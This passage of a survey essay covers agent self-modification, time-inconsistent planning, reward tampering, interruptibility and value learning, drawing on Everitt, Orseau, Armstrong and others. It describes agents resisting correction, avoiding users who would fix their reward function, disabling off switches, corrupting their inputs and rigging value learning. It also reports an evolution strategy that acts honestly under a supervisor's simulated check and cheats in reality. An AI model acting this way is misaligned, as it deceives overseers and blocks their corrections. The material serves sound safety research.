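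These exceptions give a designer little assurance. Hibbard's rule works only if the agent can take the same world action without modifying itself, and the Mars rover may not have that choice. If the shortest route goes over the rock, an ignorant rover expects to drive on as before after crossing it, so it rates the shortcut strictly better and there is no tie to break. The theorems establish that the guarantee fails if a designer replaces the realistic formula with either of the other two.

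The "if" has a weakness as well. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the realistic agent but dropped the assumption that it always finds the best action. Their agent's choices may fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. After t steps, the most it can lose from that point on, compared with the best it could have achieved, is in the worst case about

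min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially until it reaches the second, which is the most the agent can lose. With ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, that happens at step 67. This is because the agent discounts future losses. If a successor will be worthless from 66 steps ahead, the agent will then lose all 10 units, but today that loss counts for less than 0.01, which is within its margin of error. A perfect maximiser would still reject such a successor, but this agent might install it. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first term reaches the second at step 9.

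Mistaken knowledge does less damage. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it might overrate one policy and underrate another, losing up to 0.02 per step. The total discounted loss is at most 0.2, however long the agent runs. The agent treats its slightly wrong function as correct, so it has no reason to install a worse one. Tětek and colleagues prove similar fixed limits for errors in an agent's beliefs and in its discount factor.

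These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do this badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without restriction and that no human operator can correct it. Still, all real machines optimise imperfectly, so Theorem 16 alone can't guarantee that they will stay aligned with their original goals.

### Demanding a proof first

An older design requires an imperfect agent to prove that a change to itself is worthwhile before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with two programs. One acts in the world, perhaps badly, and the other searches for proofs. The machine stores axioms that describe its hardware, starting code, environment and utility function. The second program looks for a rewrite of the code, together with a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone.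 Once it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code alone for now, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. The value of the present code includes that possibility, so a provable improvement must also be better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine doesn't get stuck with small early gains, at least relative to its resources and its initial way of searching.

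The rule uses the present utility function u to compare E[u | new code] with E[u | old code]. Hibbard quotes a later paper in which Schmidhuber applies the rule to the goal itself. The machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is "useful according to the present utility function". For a perfect u-maximiser, no such proof could exist, because V(u, w) never exceeds V(u, u) when the world responds only to actions. But a Gödel machine may start out as a poor maximiser of u, so a different program could well score higher on u.

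The machine's utility also depends on computing time, so the machine has a reason to make itself faster. Everitt and colleagues' agents lack this reason because thinking does not reduce their utility.

The machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove with the time and memory it has. Some benefits may be unprovable even with unlimited resources, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. People upgrade software all the time on evidence far short of a proof, and they are usually better off for it. Schmidhuber therefore seems too quick to dismiss this limitation on the grounds that humans can't do much either if no proof exists.

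### When the world can read the program

Modification independence fails if the environment can inspect the agent. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, study this case by giving the environment read-only access to the agent's code. They use this setup to pose the Simpleton Gambit, which tests whether an agent would modify itself to its own detriment. In LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get a larger reward than it could earn any other way, but only by turning itself into a program that can take only one default action.

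Suppose the agent expects an average utility of 0.6 per step if it carries on as it is, and the environment offers it 1 per step forever once it has become a simpleton. With a discount factor of 0.9, these are worth 6 and 10. A realistic agent takes the offer because it judges the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts that the simpleton will get more utility. Everitt and colleagues describe the value functions in Orseau and Ring's paper as equivalent to their own realistic one, so the two analyses differ only in whether the environment responds to the agent's self-modification.

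A mistake would be serious because a simpleton can't correct it afterwards. If a false offer would leave the agent with nothing, the agent should accept only when it is at least 60% sure the offer is genuine.

Later models connect the agent and the world more closely. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes a model in which the environment carries out all the agent's computations. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model for agents that, like the Gödel machine, approve only changes they can prove safe.

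### Corrupting the inputs instead

The realistic chess agent won't change its utility function, but it might still cheat. Its utility function is the reward it receives, so it could alter the chess program to send a reward of 1 when it hasn't won. Everitt and colleagues say in a note that Theorem 16 doesn't rule this out. The agent would still have u₁ as its goal, and it would score highly by u₁. Both arguments of V(u, w) are still u, but u refers to a signal the agent can control.

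Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this temptation with a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's senses. Each action includes a small program that the box runs to turn the true observation into whatever the agent would like to observe. They ask which of four agents would use it.

An agent that maximises reward programs the box to show a reward of 1. It may be unsure at first that the box exists, but it grows more confident as it explores. If it can earn an average reward of r without the box, it starts using the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), which is about 67% for r = 0.5. An agent whose goal is to observe a particular thing programs the box to show it that thing. An agent whose goal is to predict its own observations correctly makes them predictable.

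The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. It gains utility by ruling out possible explanations of its world, and it learns nothing about the world beyond the box from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may therefore be the best basis for general artificial intelligence, though they offer arguments rather than full proofs. Avoiding the box is also a low standard for such a recommendation, because an agent that only wants to learn about the world has no particular reason to care what happens to people.

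They also note that a Gödel machine wouldn't avoid the box. If its utility function is the reward it receives, it could prove that using the box is an improvement, so checking a change first doesn't help when the agent judges it by the wrong standard.

The box becomes more dangerous when the environment can change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the reward-maximiser either keeps its own program or becomes a simpleton. With the box, it can get maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact, so its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. The hedonistic chess agent may also end up as a survival agent, but by changing the function that scores its percepts rather than the percepts themselves.

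To keep an agent from corrupting its inputs, Hibbard proposes defining its utility by the state of the world in its learned model instead of by what it observes. In one of his examples, the agent observes an on-off variable and must guess its value one step ahead. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random one. If the agent doesn't alter its observations, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites them, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves its inputs alone.

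Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples but no general proof, and he admits that an agent in a fully predictable world would stop needing observations once it had learned the rules. Proposition 4 addresses the risk that an agent that won't deceive itself might rewrite its utility function into one that favors self-deception. His later paper, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, deals with agents that corrupt the source of their rewards in the environment.

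### What a stable goal costs

Even when Theorem 16 fully applies, it guarantees only that results are good as measured by u₁. Everitt and colleagues list some cases where this isn't quite what designers want.

An agent that acts optimally by its own beliefs may never test them, so designers often make learning programs explore by taking some random actions. Random actions usually lower the agent's expected utility by its own estimate, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop taking them. Ring and Orseau give an example of an agent getting stuck without exploration, in which the environment deletes a survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers deletion likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it would never find out if the action had become safe.

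Learning about goals can cause a similar conflict. Some designers want a machine to begin with a rough utility function and revise it as it finds out what people value. A realistic agent judges those revisions by the rough function, so it sees its later versions as successors with the wrong goals and has a reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. This conflict doesn't arise if a single fixed utility function specifies how the agent should use new evidence, because learning then doesn't replace the function.

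The agent will also resist correction by others. Suppose the designers wanted v = (6, 10, 0) but wrote u = (10, 6, 0) by mistake. Correcting the agent raises the value of its choice from V(v, u) = 6 to V(v, v) = 10 by the designers' standard, but lowers it from V(u, u) = 10 to V(u, v) = 6 by the agent's. The agent is not making an error when it resists, and predicting the effects of the correction more accurately would only confirm its view. Designers might offset its loss with a compensation term. An ignorant agent, which expects to go on choosing A after the correction, would need no compensation, but it would accept a harmful change just as readily.

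## Planning for a future self with other preferences

People can face the same problem without rewriting anything, because their preferences may shift as time passes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who has a fixed stock of goods and draws up the best plan for using it over the years. He found that this person would generally not keep to the plan, even if the future turned out just as expected.

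People tend to give a future pleasure less weight the further away it is. Strotz distinguishes this from caring about a particular date. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason applies equally in March and August. But if he gives the champagne less weight because it is six months off, the weight will rise as September approaches, and his plans will change with it.

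Such plans reliably survive only if the weight given to later years falls at a constant rate. Suppose each year counts for 90% as much as the one before. In 1956, a person values 1958 at 90% of 1957, and will still do so when 1957 arrives, so they have no reason to revise the plan. Strotz shows that no other pattern has this property if the weights depend only on how far away each year is. Preferences about risk can also change. Shefrin (2025) notes that people plan which risks they would accept tomorrow, then change their minds as events unfold.

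Someone who doesn't notice that their preferences will change will keep making plans and dropping them. Strotz calls this person a spendthrift. Someone who does notice can commit in advance by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. If that isn't possible, they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. Strotz says he committed himself by taking his annual salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments.

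### What a commitment is worth

Economists often model this pattern with a present-bias factor, which multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate. Suppose the factor is 0.5 and there is no other discounting. On day two, a person will choose between a reward of 6 that day and a reward of 10 on day three.

| | 6 on day two | 10 on day three |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on day one | 3 | 5 |
| Judged on day two | 6 | 5 |

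Let u and w be the utility functions of the day-one and day-two selves. The day-two self takes the 6, so V(u, w) = 3, while V(u, u) = 5. A person who foresees this on day one will pay up to 2 to rule out the earlier reward. If the payment comes out of the day-three reward instead, it can be as high as 4, because on day one that money also counts at half its value.

A naive planner expects to wait for the 10 anyway, so it won't pay to commit itself to waiting. It may even pay for an option it won't use. Suppose the 6 is free, but keeping the day-three reward available costs 1 on day one. The naive planner pays, because it expects 5 − 1 = 4, which is better than the 3 that the 6 is worth on day one. On day two it takes the 6 anyway and ends up with 3 − 1 = 2. A planner that predicted this would not have paid and would have ended up with 3.

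Strotz thought it odd that people don't commit themselves more often, and attributed this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities. In the example, suppose there is a chance p that the day-three reward never arrives, and that nobody will know until then. Committing is worth 5 × (1 − p) and leaving the choice open is worth 3, so committing only makes sense if p is below 40%.

The commitment also looks worse to the day-two self it binds, giving V(w, u) = 5 instead of V(w, w) = 6. Strotz doubted that there was any neutral way to settle whose judgment should count, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared the problem to a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the income from an estate. One brother dies each year, the oldest first, and each new head of the family would divide the income differently. Strotz's tentative practical answer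 was to trust people's decisions about their own future as long as none of the dates involved is close. This judgment about people favours the day-one self, but calculating V(u, w) can't provide it.

### Many selves and two value functions

With more than two dates, each self has to predict a whole series of later selves, all biased towards their own present. Harris and Laibson (2001), in *Dynamic Choices of Hyperbolic Consumers*, solved this problem for a consumer with an uncertain income and a limit on borrowing. The standard way to write it uses two linked functions, a current value W and a continuation value U. If x is the consumer's wealth, c is spending and r(c) is the pleasure it brings,

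W(x) = max over c of r(c) + βδE[U(x′)]

U(x) = r(c*) + δE[U(x′)]

Here x′ is next period's wealth, β is the present-bias factor, δ is an ordinary discount factor, and c* is the spending that achieves the maximum in the first line. Only W involves a choice. U is the value of that choice without the bias, as an earlier self would judge it. In the example, the day-two self compares 6 with 0.5 × 10 and takes the 6, so W = 6 and U = 6. The day-one self halves U and gets 3.

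This resembles the two-pass method for computing V(u, w), except that W is now computed from the next period's U instead of W, because today's self knows it won't be making tomorrow's choice. Two numbers are enough even for a long life, since all the earlier selves agree on how to weigh the periods after today against one another.

Harris and Laibson found that these consumers behave as if they are more impatient when their next self will spend a larger share of any extra wealth at once. If that share is m, the effective discount factor is δ(1 − m + βm). With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, this factor is 0.9 if the next self spends a fifth of an extra dollar and 0.6 if it spends four fifths. Today's self thinks the next self saves too little, so it is more willing to leave money to a next self that will save most of it.

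Commitment can also be described as a choice between menus, where a menu is the set of options left for the later self. If the person predicts that self correctly, a menu M has the value

u(x), where x is the option in M that maximises w

Economists call V(u, w), with M as the available options, the Strotz representation. In the example, the full menu is worth 3 and the menu with only the day-three reward is worth 5, so adding an option makes the menu worse. This could never happen if the later self chose according to u. When the later self is indifferent, the usual convention is that it picks whatever the earlier self prefers.

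But paying for the smaller menu doesn't prove that a person expects to give in. They may expect to resist and find the effort unpleasant. One way to model this gives the menu a value of

max over x in M of [u(x) + w(x)] − max over x in M of w(x)

The day-two reward scores 3 + 6 = 9 in the first term and the day-three reward scores 5 + 5 = 10, so this person waits. The full menu is worth 10 − 6 = 4, 1 less than the menu without the temptation. They would give up 1 unit of utility to commit, even though they would choose the day-three reward either way. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to see what people do when they can't commit. The second formula also depends on the scale of w, because it adds w to u. If we at least double w, resisting is no longer worth the effort, and the full menu is worth 3 again.

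### Postponing forever

Strotz's consumer uses a single pattern of weights that slides forward with time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let an artificial agent use a completely different list of weights at every step. They prove that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if each later list is a multiple of the first over the remaining dates. Such an agent has the same preferences throughout its life, because only the scale of its weights changes. An agent that weights everything equally up to a fixed date and ignores everything after it is consistent by this test.

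An agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead may make plans that its future self won't follow. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next. It can stop at any time and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At each step it prefers the slightly larger reward one step away, so it waits forever and collects nothing. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 would stop at the third step and collect 3/4. Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead and so have the same flaw in principle, though Lattimore and Hutter say that serious cases seem rare, presumably because most games don't reward waiting in this way.

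They measure the damage by the agent's regret, V(u, u) − V(u, w), where u uses the first list of weights and w is the policy that the series of later selves produces. When the lists used at different steps are nearly the same, the regret is small, so rounding errors in a constant discount factor, for instance, can't cause a disaster like the one above.

Another example shows how the three ways of planning differ. An agent can take an immediate reward that its first self values at 8, or move on to a second choice between outcomes that the first self values at 5 and 9. The second self uses different weights and prefers the outcome worth 5 to the first self. A naive agent moves on, hoping for 9, and gets 5. A consistent planner foresees this and takes the 8. Only an agent that can bind its second self gets the 9, so the ability to commit is worth 1 to an agent that predicts its own choices correctly.

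Consistent planning has a weakness, because its prediction of what later selves will do may not be unique. The agent that looks one step ahead would rather wait if it expects its next self to stop, but if it expects its next self to wait, stopping now is its only chance of a reward it cares about. Lattimore and Hutter find two stable patterns. In one, the odd-numbered selves would stop, and in the other, the even-numbered selves would. The first self prefers the second pattern, which brings 2/3 instead of 1/2, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the later selves will follow it. They also have to know every list of weights in advance. Lattimore and Hutter regard the lack of a unique answer as another reason to build agents with consistent weights.

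### Judging by the current reward function

Designers can't always avoid changing an agent's preferences, since they may have to correct its reward function while it is running. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) ask when a learning agent would interfere with such a change. The agent's implemented reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer that turns information about the world into a number. The user may update this program, and a capable agent might find a way to alter it.

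A standard agent tries to maximise the rewards it will actually receive. At a later step t, it expects a score of R_t(s_t), where s_t is the state of the world and R_t is whichever function is in force by then. Like the hedonistic agent, it can gain by installing a more generous function. In current-reward-function optimisation, the agent at step k scores every future state with the function it has now:

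R_k(s_k+1) + R_k(s_k+2) + ... up to the last step

This settles which reward function is used to evaluate plans. But the agent at step k + 1 will choose its actions using R_k+1, and if that function is different, the agent may drop its earlier plan. For example, it might push rocks into a goal area for a while, then receive an update and push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is the time-inconsistency Lattimore and Hutter studied, with reward functions in place of lists of weights.

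Two kinds of planner respond differently to a possible change in their reward function. A change-considering planner works backwards from the last step. For each state it might reach and each reward function it might have by then, it finds the action it would take and scores the results by the reward function it has at the earlier step. This is Strotz's consistent planning, and the realistic agent in the 2016 model of self-modification works on the same principle. A change-ignoring planner compares policies as if it would choose every later action by its present reward function, so it doesn't need to predict future reward functions. Like the ignorant agent in the 2016 model and Strotz's spendthrift, it may later depart from the policy it chose.

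### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare these designs in a small grid where an agent moves rocks and diamonds by walking into them. At each step, the agent's reward is

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The numbers d and r are each either 1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are d = 1 and r = −1, but the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks instead. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user sets d and r to the intended values. Each number also has a control square, and stepping on it flips that number's sign. The designers want the agent to meet the user and leave the control squares alone, but it is free to do otherwise.

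| Agent | Treatment of its reward function | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both numbers to 1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Change-considering | Avoids the user and the control squares | Rocks |
| Change-ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor uses the control squares | Diamonds |

Once the standard agent has changed both numbers, it earns 2 per step for having one rock and one diamond in the goal area. The same two objects would score 0 under both the initial and the intended function.

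For the other agents, let u be the initial function and v the intended one, and suppose there is room for just one object. The change-considering planner predicts that after a correction it would deliver a diamond, so it compares V(u, u) = 1 with V(u, v) = −1 and walks around the user. The change-ignoring planner expects to deliver a rock whether or not it meets the user, so it makes no detour and the user corrects it on the way.

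The good result depends on the layout of the grid. The change-ignoring planner sets out to fetch rocks and ends up with diamonds only because its route takes it past the user. If the user stood in a far corner, the planner would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks indefinitely. If the control square for d lay on the shortest route, the planner would walk over it. Both numbers would then be 1, and the planner would start gathering everything, like the standard agent.

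### What the reward function may affect

Everitt and colleagues draw an agent's decision problem as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, to find out what the agent has reason to influence. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In the change-considering planner's diagram, such a path runs through its next reward function. The planner's present action affects that function, which affects its next action, which affects the state of the world and hence the reward as measured by its current function. Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the planner's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

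The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

It must also be uninformative about how the world will respond to the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent may alter the function just to see whether the user's reaction reveals something useful.

The reward function must also be state-based, meaning it scores the state of the world and not future reward functions. If it gave points for staying in use, the agent would have a reason to protect it even if a replacement led to identical behaviour.

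Together these assumptions amount to the modification independence of the 2016 model, but the two planners don't need the same ones. If the reward function is private and state-based, a change-ignoring planner has no reason to influence it. It plans as though it will never see its later reward functions, so it doesn't expect to learn anything from them.

A planner can change the numbers in its reward function and still preserve it, in this sense, as long as every policy that is best under the new function is also best under the old one. A new function that makes two policies tie for best would fail this test if the old function ranked one of them higher, because the later self might pick the other.

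### Accidents and corrections

A change-considering planner resists both accidental changes to its reward function and deliberate corrections, while a change-ignoring planner resists neither. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between them depends on whether protection against accidents matters more than letting the user make changes. During development, when the first reward function is quite likely to be wrong, this seems to favour the change-ignoring planner. But its designers then have to protect the reward function themselves, by controlling who can access it and keeping the agent away from hazards.

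The false forecast can also waste the agent's work. Suppose the user will change the agent's goal at noon, and the agent can either start moving a boulder worth 10, which takes until evening, or bring in a small rock worth 3 by noon. A planner that ignores the change starts on the boulder and abandons it halfway, even if it has been told about the update. It gets 0 by its original utility function, and the user gains nothing from the morning's work either. The planner could also do something irreversible before noon, such as crushing diamonds that it will want in the afternoon. A planner that expects its goals to change has some reason to keep its options open, and designs based on uninfluenceable learning are meant to keep this foresight without giving the agent a reason to steer the change.

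Everitt and colleagues extend the analysis to changes in an agent's beliefs. These matter if the agent's rewards depend on its learned model of the world, as Hibbard proposed, because training can change how the model encodes the same belief. The model might store 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1) before a round of training and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. A reward function that takes these numbers as input would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. A change-considering planner may therefore resist further training of its model unless somebody updates the reward function to match, while a change-ignoring planner has no reason to resist.

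### Q-learning and Sarsa

A designer may get one of these planners without choosing it, because learning algorithms already contain an assumption about who will make the later decisions. Q-learning stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After a step that brings a reward R and leads to a state s′, it moves the estimate towards

R + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards R + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Another algorithm, Sarsa, moves it towards R + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that follows. These formulas can give different values when a supervisor can override the agent. Suppose the best action in s′ is worth 10, but the supervisor always forces one worth 0, with R = 0 and γ = 0.9. Q-learning values going to s′ at 9, as if the agent would be free to act there. If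 Sarsa uses the forced action, it values going to s′ at 0, and the agent learns to avoid supervised states.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, used this difference to look for agents that wouldn't learn to prevent or seek human interruptions. They proved that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa gains it with a small change. They also extended the result, at least in deterministic environments, to ideal agents that no computer could run.

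Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised the problem to any process that replaces the agent's chosen action with another, including damage to the agent. The reward function stays the same, but the effect on planning is similar because something other than the agent's present policy determines what happens next. They also corrected researchers' earlier suggestion that Sarsa takes overrides into account because it is "on-policy", meaning that it learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning learns about the best one. They split Sarsa into two versions, both on-policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happened next, while Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would have chosen. They proved that Virtual Sarsa ends up ignoring overrides, as Q-learning does.

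They tested these algorithms alongside an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that get the most reward. In one grid, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In another, the agent can step on a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions are random afterward.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
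|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaves well in both grids. Those that leave the off switch alone do so because they ignore the loss of control, which is also why they drink the whisky.

A third test gives the agent a chance to deceive its supervisor. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and in either task it can work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. The agent has a 10% chance of ending up in the task it didn't choose.

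Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to cheat in both the simulation and reality, and were caught, with an average score of −2.6. Empirical Sarsa anticipated this and chose the simulation instead, where it cheated and averaged 0.6. An honest policy would have averaged 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving honestly in the simulation and cheating in reality, averaging 2.7. Each algorithm reached the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of these, despite their low scores, because their failed attempts to cheat show the supervisor that the reward function has a flaw.

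The proofs apply to learners that keep a separate estimate for every state-action pair and try each pair infinitely often, and the experiments used very small worlds. They are weak evidence about large neural networks, which can learn from other parts of their training to predict how they will be supervised. They do show, with Q-learning as an example, that an agent that learns from rewards doesn't necessarily take overrides into account.

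Langlois and Everitt also describe a way to get good behaviour in both grids. The designer can treat the effect of the whisky as part of the world by recording the action the agent chose, rather than the random one that replaced it. Q-learning then learns that choosing to walk forward while drunk often leads somewhere else, and it avoids the bottle. If the designer still treats the off switch as an override, the agent continues to leave the switch alone. This method works only if the replacement depends on nothing about the policy except the chosen action, so it wouldn't cover a supervisor who inspects the whole policy. The designer also has to decide before training which changes are accidents the agent should foresee and which are corrections it should ignore.

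## Which utility should judge when values are being learned

Designers who can't write down the right utility function may want an agent to learn it from people. But a realistic agent judges every plan by its current utility function, so it has reason to resist changing it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) showed that such an agent may refuse to ask what it should value, even when it has no idea and asking would use no resources.

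### Cake or Death

The example takes its name from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks u_c, which counts cakes, and u_d, which counts deaths, are equally likely to be the correct utility function. It can ask which is correct before it acts, and the answer will settle the question.

Let m be the even mixture of the two functions. It scores one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, so an agent that doesn't ask will cause the deaths, and V(m, m) = 1.5. If it asks, it will go on to maximise either u_c or u_d. Judged by m, asking is worth

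½V(m, u_c) + ½V(m, u_d) = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 1

The agent therefore doesn't ask. It correctly predicts that it would bake a cake if it were told that cake is right, but it gives that cake only half a point, as though it had learned nothing from the answer.

The result changes if the agent judges each future by the utility function it will hold in that future:

½V(u_c, u_c) + ½V(u_d, u_d) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

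Asking is now better than not asking, which is still worth 1.5. Armstrong's general rule is to choose the action a that maximises

Σ P(x | a) × [Σ P(u is correct | x) × u(x)]

The outer sum is over possible worlds x, and the inner sum is over the candidate utility functions. The agent that won't ask uses the probability that u is correct given its current evidence and its action, which is 50% whichever answer it later hears. The two formulas look almost the same, and Armstrong warns that it is easy to make this mistake without realising.

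The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* gives a milder case. A drone has to deliver a sandwich to somebody who is either at home or at work, and it can find out which at a small loss of utility. It starts with equal weight on two utility functions, one that favours going to the home and one that favours going to the workplace. Suppose reaching the right place is worth 1 and finding out reduces utility by 0.1. Under the even mixture, going to either place is worth 0.5 and finding out first is worth 0.4, so the drone doesn't find out, even though doing so would have led it to the right place. Finding out is worth 0.9 when judged by the utility function the drone would have afterwards.

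This is compatible with the results on self-modification, where the hedonistic agent gave itself the maximum score by judging the future with its future utility function. That agent counts whatever function it ends up with, while Armstrong's rule weights each function by its probability of being correct. How well this weighting protects against such self-modification depends on the agent's standard of correctness, which is whatever its designers programmed. If their rule accepts any answer from a programmer, it also accepts one that the agent obtained by bribery.

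### Answers the agent can foresee

Suppose the agent has worked out from earlier evidence that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth V(u_c, u_c) = 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay evenly split until it hears the answer. So it doesn't ask, and it causes three deaths. If its options were three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3, and it would give up up to 1.5 units to hear an answer it already expects.

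Whether the agent has an incentive to ask or to avoid asking depends on the units. If each death counted for only a sixth of a point, the agent's best option without asking in the original case would be to bake the cake, for a score of 0.5. It would then want to ask first, because the answer would raise the score of the same cake to 1.

Armstrong calls this behaviour motivated value selection. A capable agent could get the answer it prefers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until that person is tired, or adjusting the wording of the question. He mentions the trolley problem, in which people tend to react differently to diverting a train onto one person and pushing someone in front of it, though the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from people's answers could pick the cases that support the conclusion it prefers.

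Probability theory already rules out the equivalent for factual beliefs. If a Bayesian agent expects evidence about whether it will rain, the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal its present probability. Armstrong asks the same of values and calls the condition conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

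E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct)

The agent can still learn a lot by asking. When it doesn't know the answer in advance, asking moves the probability of u_c from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but the average stays at 0.5. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already give u_c a probability of 1, so it bakes a cake whether or not it asks.

An agent can meet this condition and still avoid learning which values are right. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, where the two things are cake and death, and it will find out which is easier to make before it acts. Without more information about its values, it will make three of the easier thing, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source would tell it that the harder thing is the right one. It would then make one of the harder thing and score 1, so it avoids the source. The condition still holds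 because cake and death are symmetric here, so the probability of u_c averages 0.5 whatever the agent does.

The shift appears only when we hold a fact fixed. If cake is easy, hearing the advice takes the probability of u_c from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold conditional on every fact h:

E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h)

If an agent knows the source would tell it that the hard option is right, it must already believe that, so it gains nothing by not listening.

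Armstrong doubts that this agent can be built. Designers might start with rough probabilities and adjust them until the equalities hold, but he isn't sure this would work in general, and he worries that extreme values might distort the result. The condition may also be too strong to be useful unless it covers only some facts. An agent that met it would have no special desire to learn its values, and would ask about them only when the answer could improve its decisions. Adding such a desire would upset the balance, because the agent might then avoid people whose contrary opinions could make it less certain. Armstrong turns instead to a design that compensates the agent for each change of values.

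### One utility function over histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had already proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. As *Value learners & wireheading* describes it, the agent has a rule that gives the probability of each candidate function after any history. It scores a complete history h by averaging the candidates with those probabilities:

M(h) = Σ P(u | h) × u(h)

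According to the post, changing utility functions in this way "just gives you back a utility function". The probability rule and the candidates stay the same throughout the agent's life, so M is an ordinary fixed function from histories to numbers.

In Cake or Death, M assigns 1 to the history in which the agent asks, hears "cake" and bakes one. It assigns 3 to asking, hearing "death" and causing three deaths, and 1.5 to causing three deaths without asking. When the agent can't foresee the answer, it asks, and V(M, M) = 2. M is its utility function both before and after the answer, so judging by the current function is the same as judging by the future one. M reduces to m if the agent never learns anything, and the agent that won't ask makes the mistake of applying m to futures in which it has learned something. The rule of judging by the current utility function therefore still works, provided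 that function covers whole histories, including the answers in them. A realistic agent with M as its goal would protect its way of learning for the same reason it would protect any other goal.

It would protect a bad way of learning as firmly as a good one. When the agent foresees the answer "cake", M still assigns 1 to asking and 1.5 to keeping quiet, so an agent that keeps quiet has calculated correctly from a bad M that its designers chose. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) treats motivated value selection as one case of a wider problem, an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition.

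Inspecting the combined function M won't reveal whether an agent can steer its learning, as Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A designer could have written the same M for an agent that learns nothing about its values and simply prefers some histories to others. They therefore define good and bad learning by the process that produces M.

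M applies only to complete histories, which in practice are usually too long to evaluate. An agent that instead looks only N steps ahead would want to change itself to look N − 1 steps ahead next time, then N − 2, so that it kept aiming at the same stretch of the future. *Value learners & wireheading* concludes that value learners "do not play well with approximation". Lattimore and Hutter's fixed-horizon agents conflict with their later selves in the same way.

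### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. In an unriggable process, that average is the same for every policy. They also define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function R depends only on the environment μ, and the history h merely provides evidence about which environment the agent is in:

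P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one may still be influenceable.

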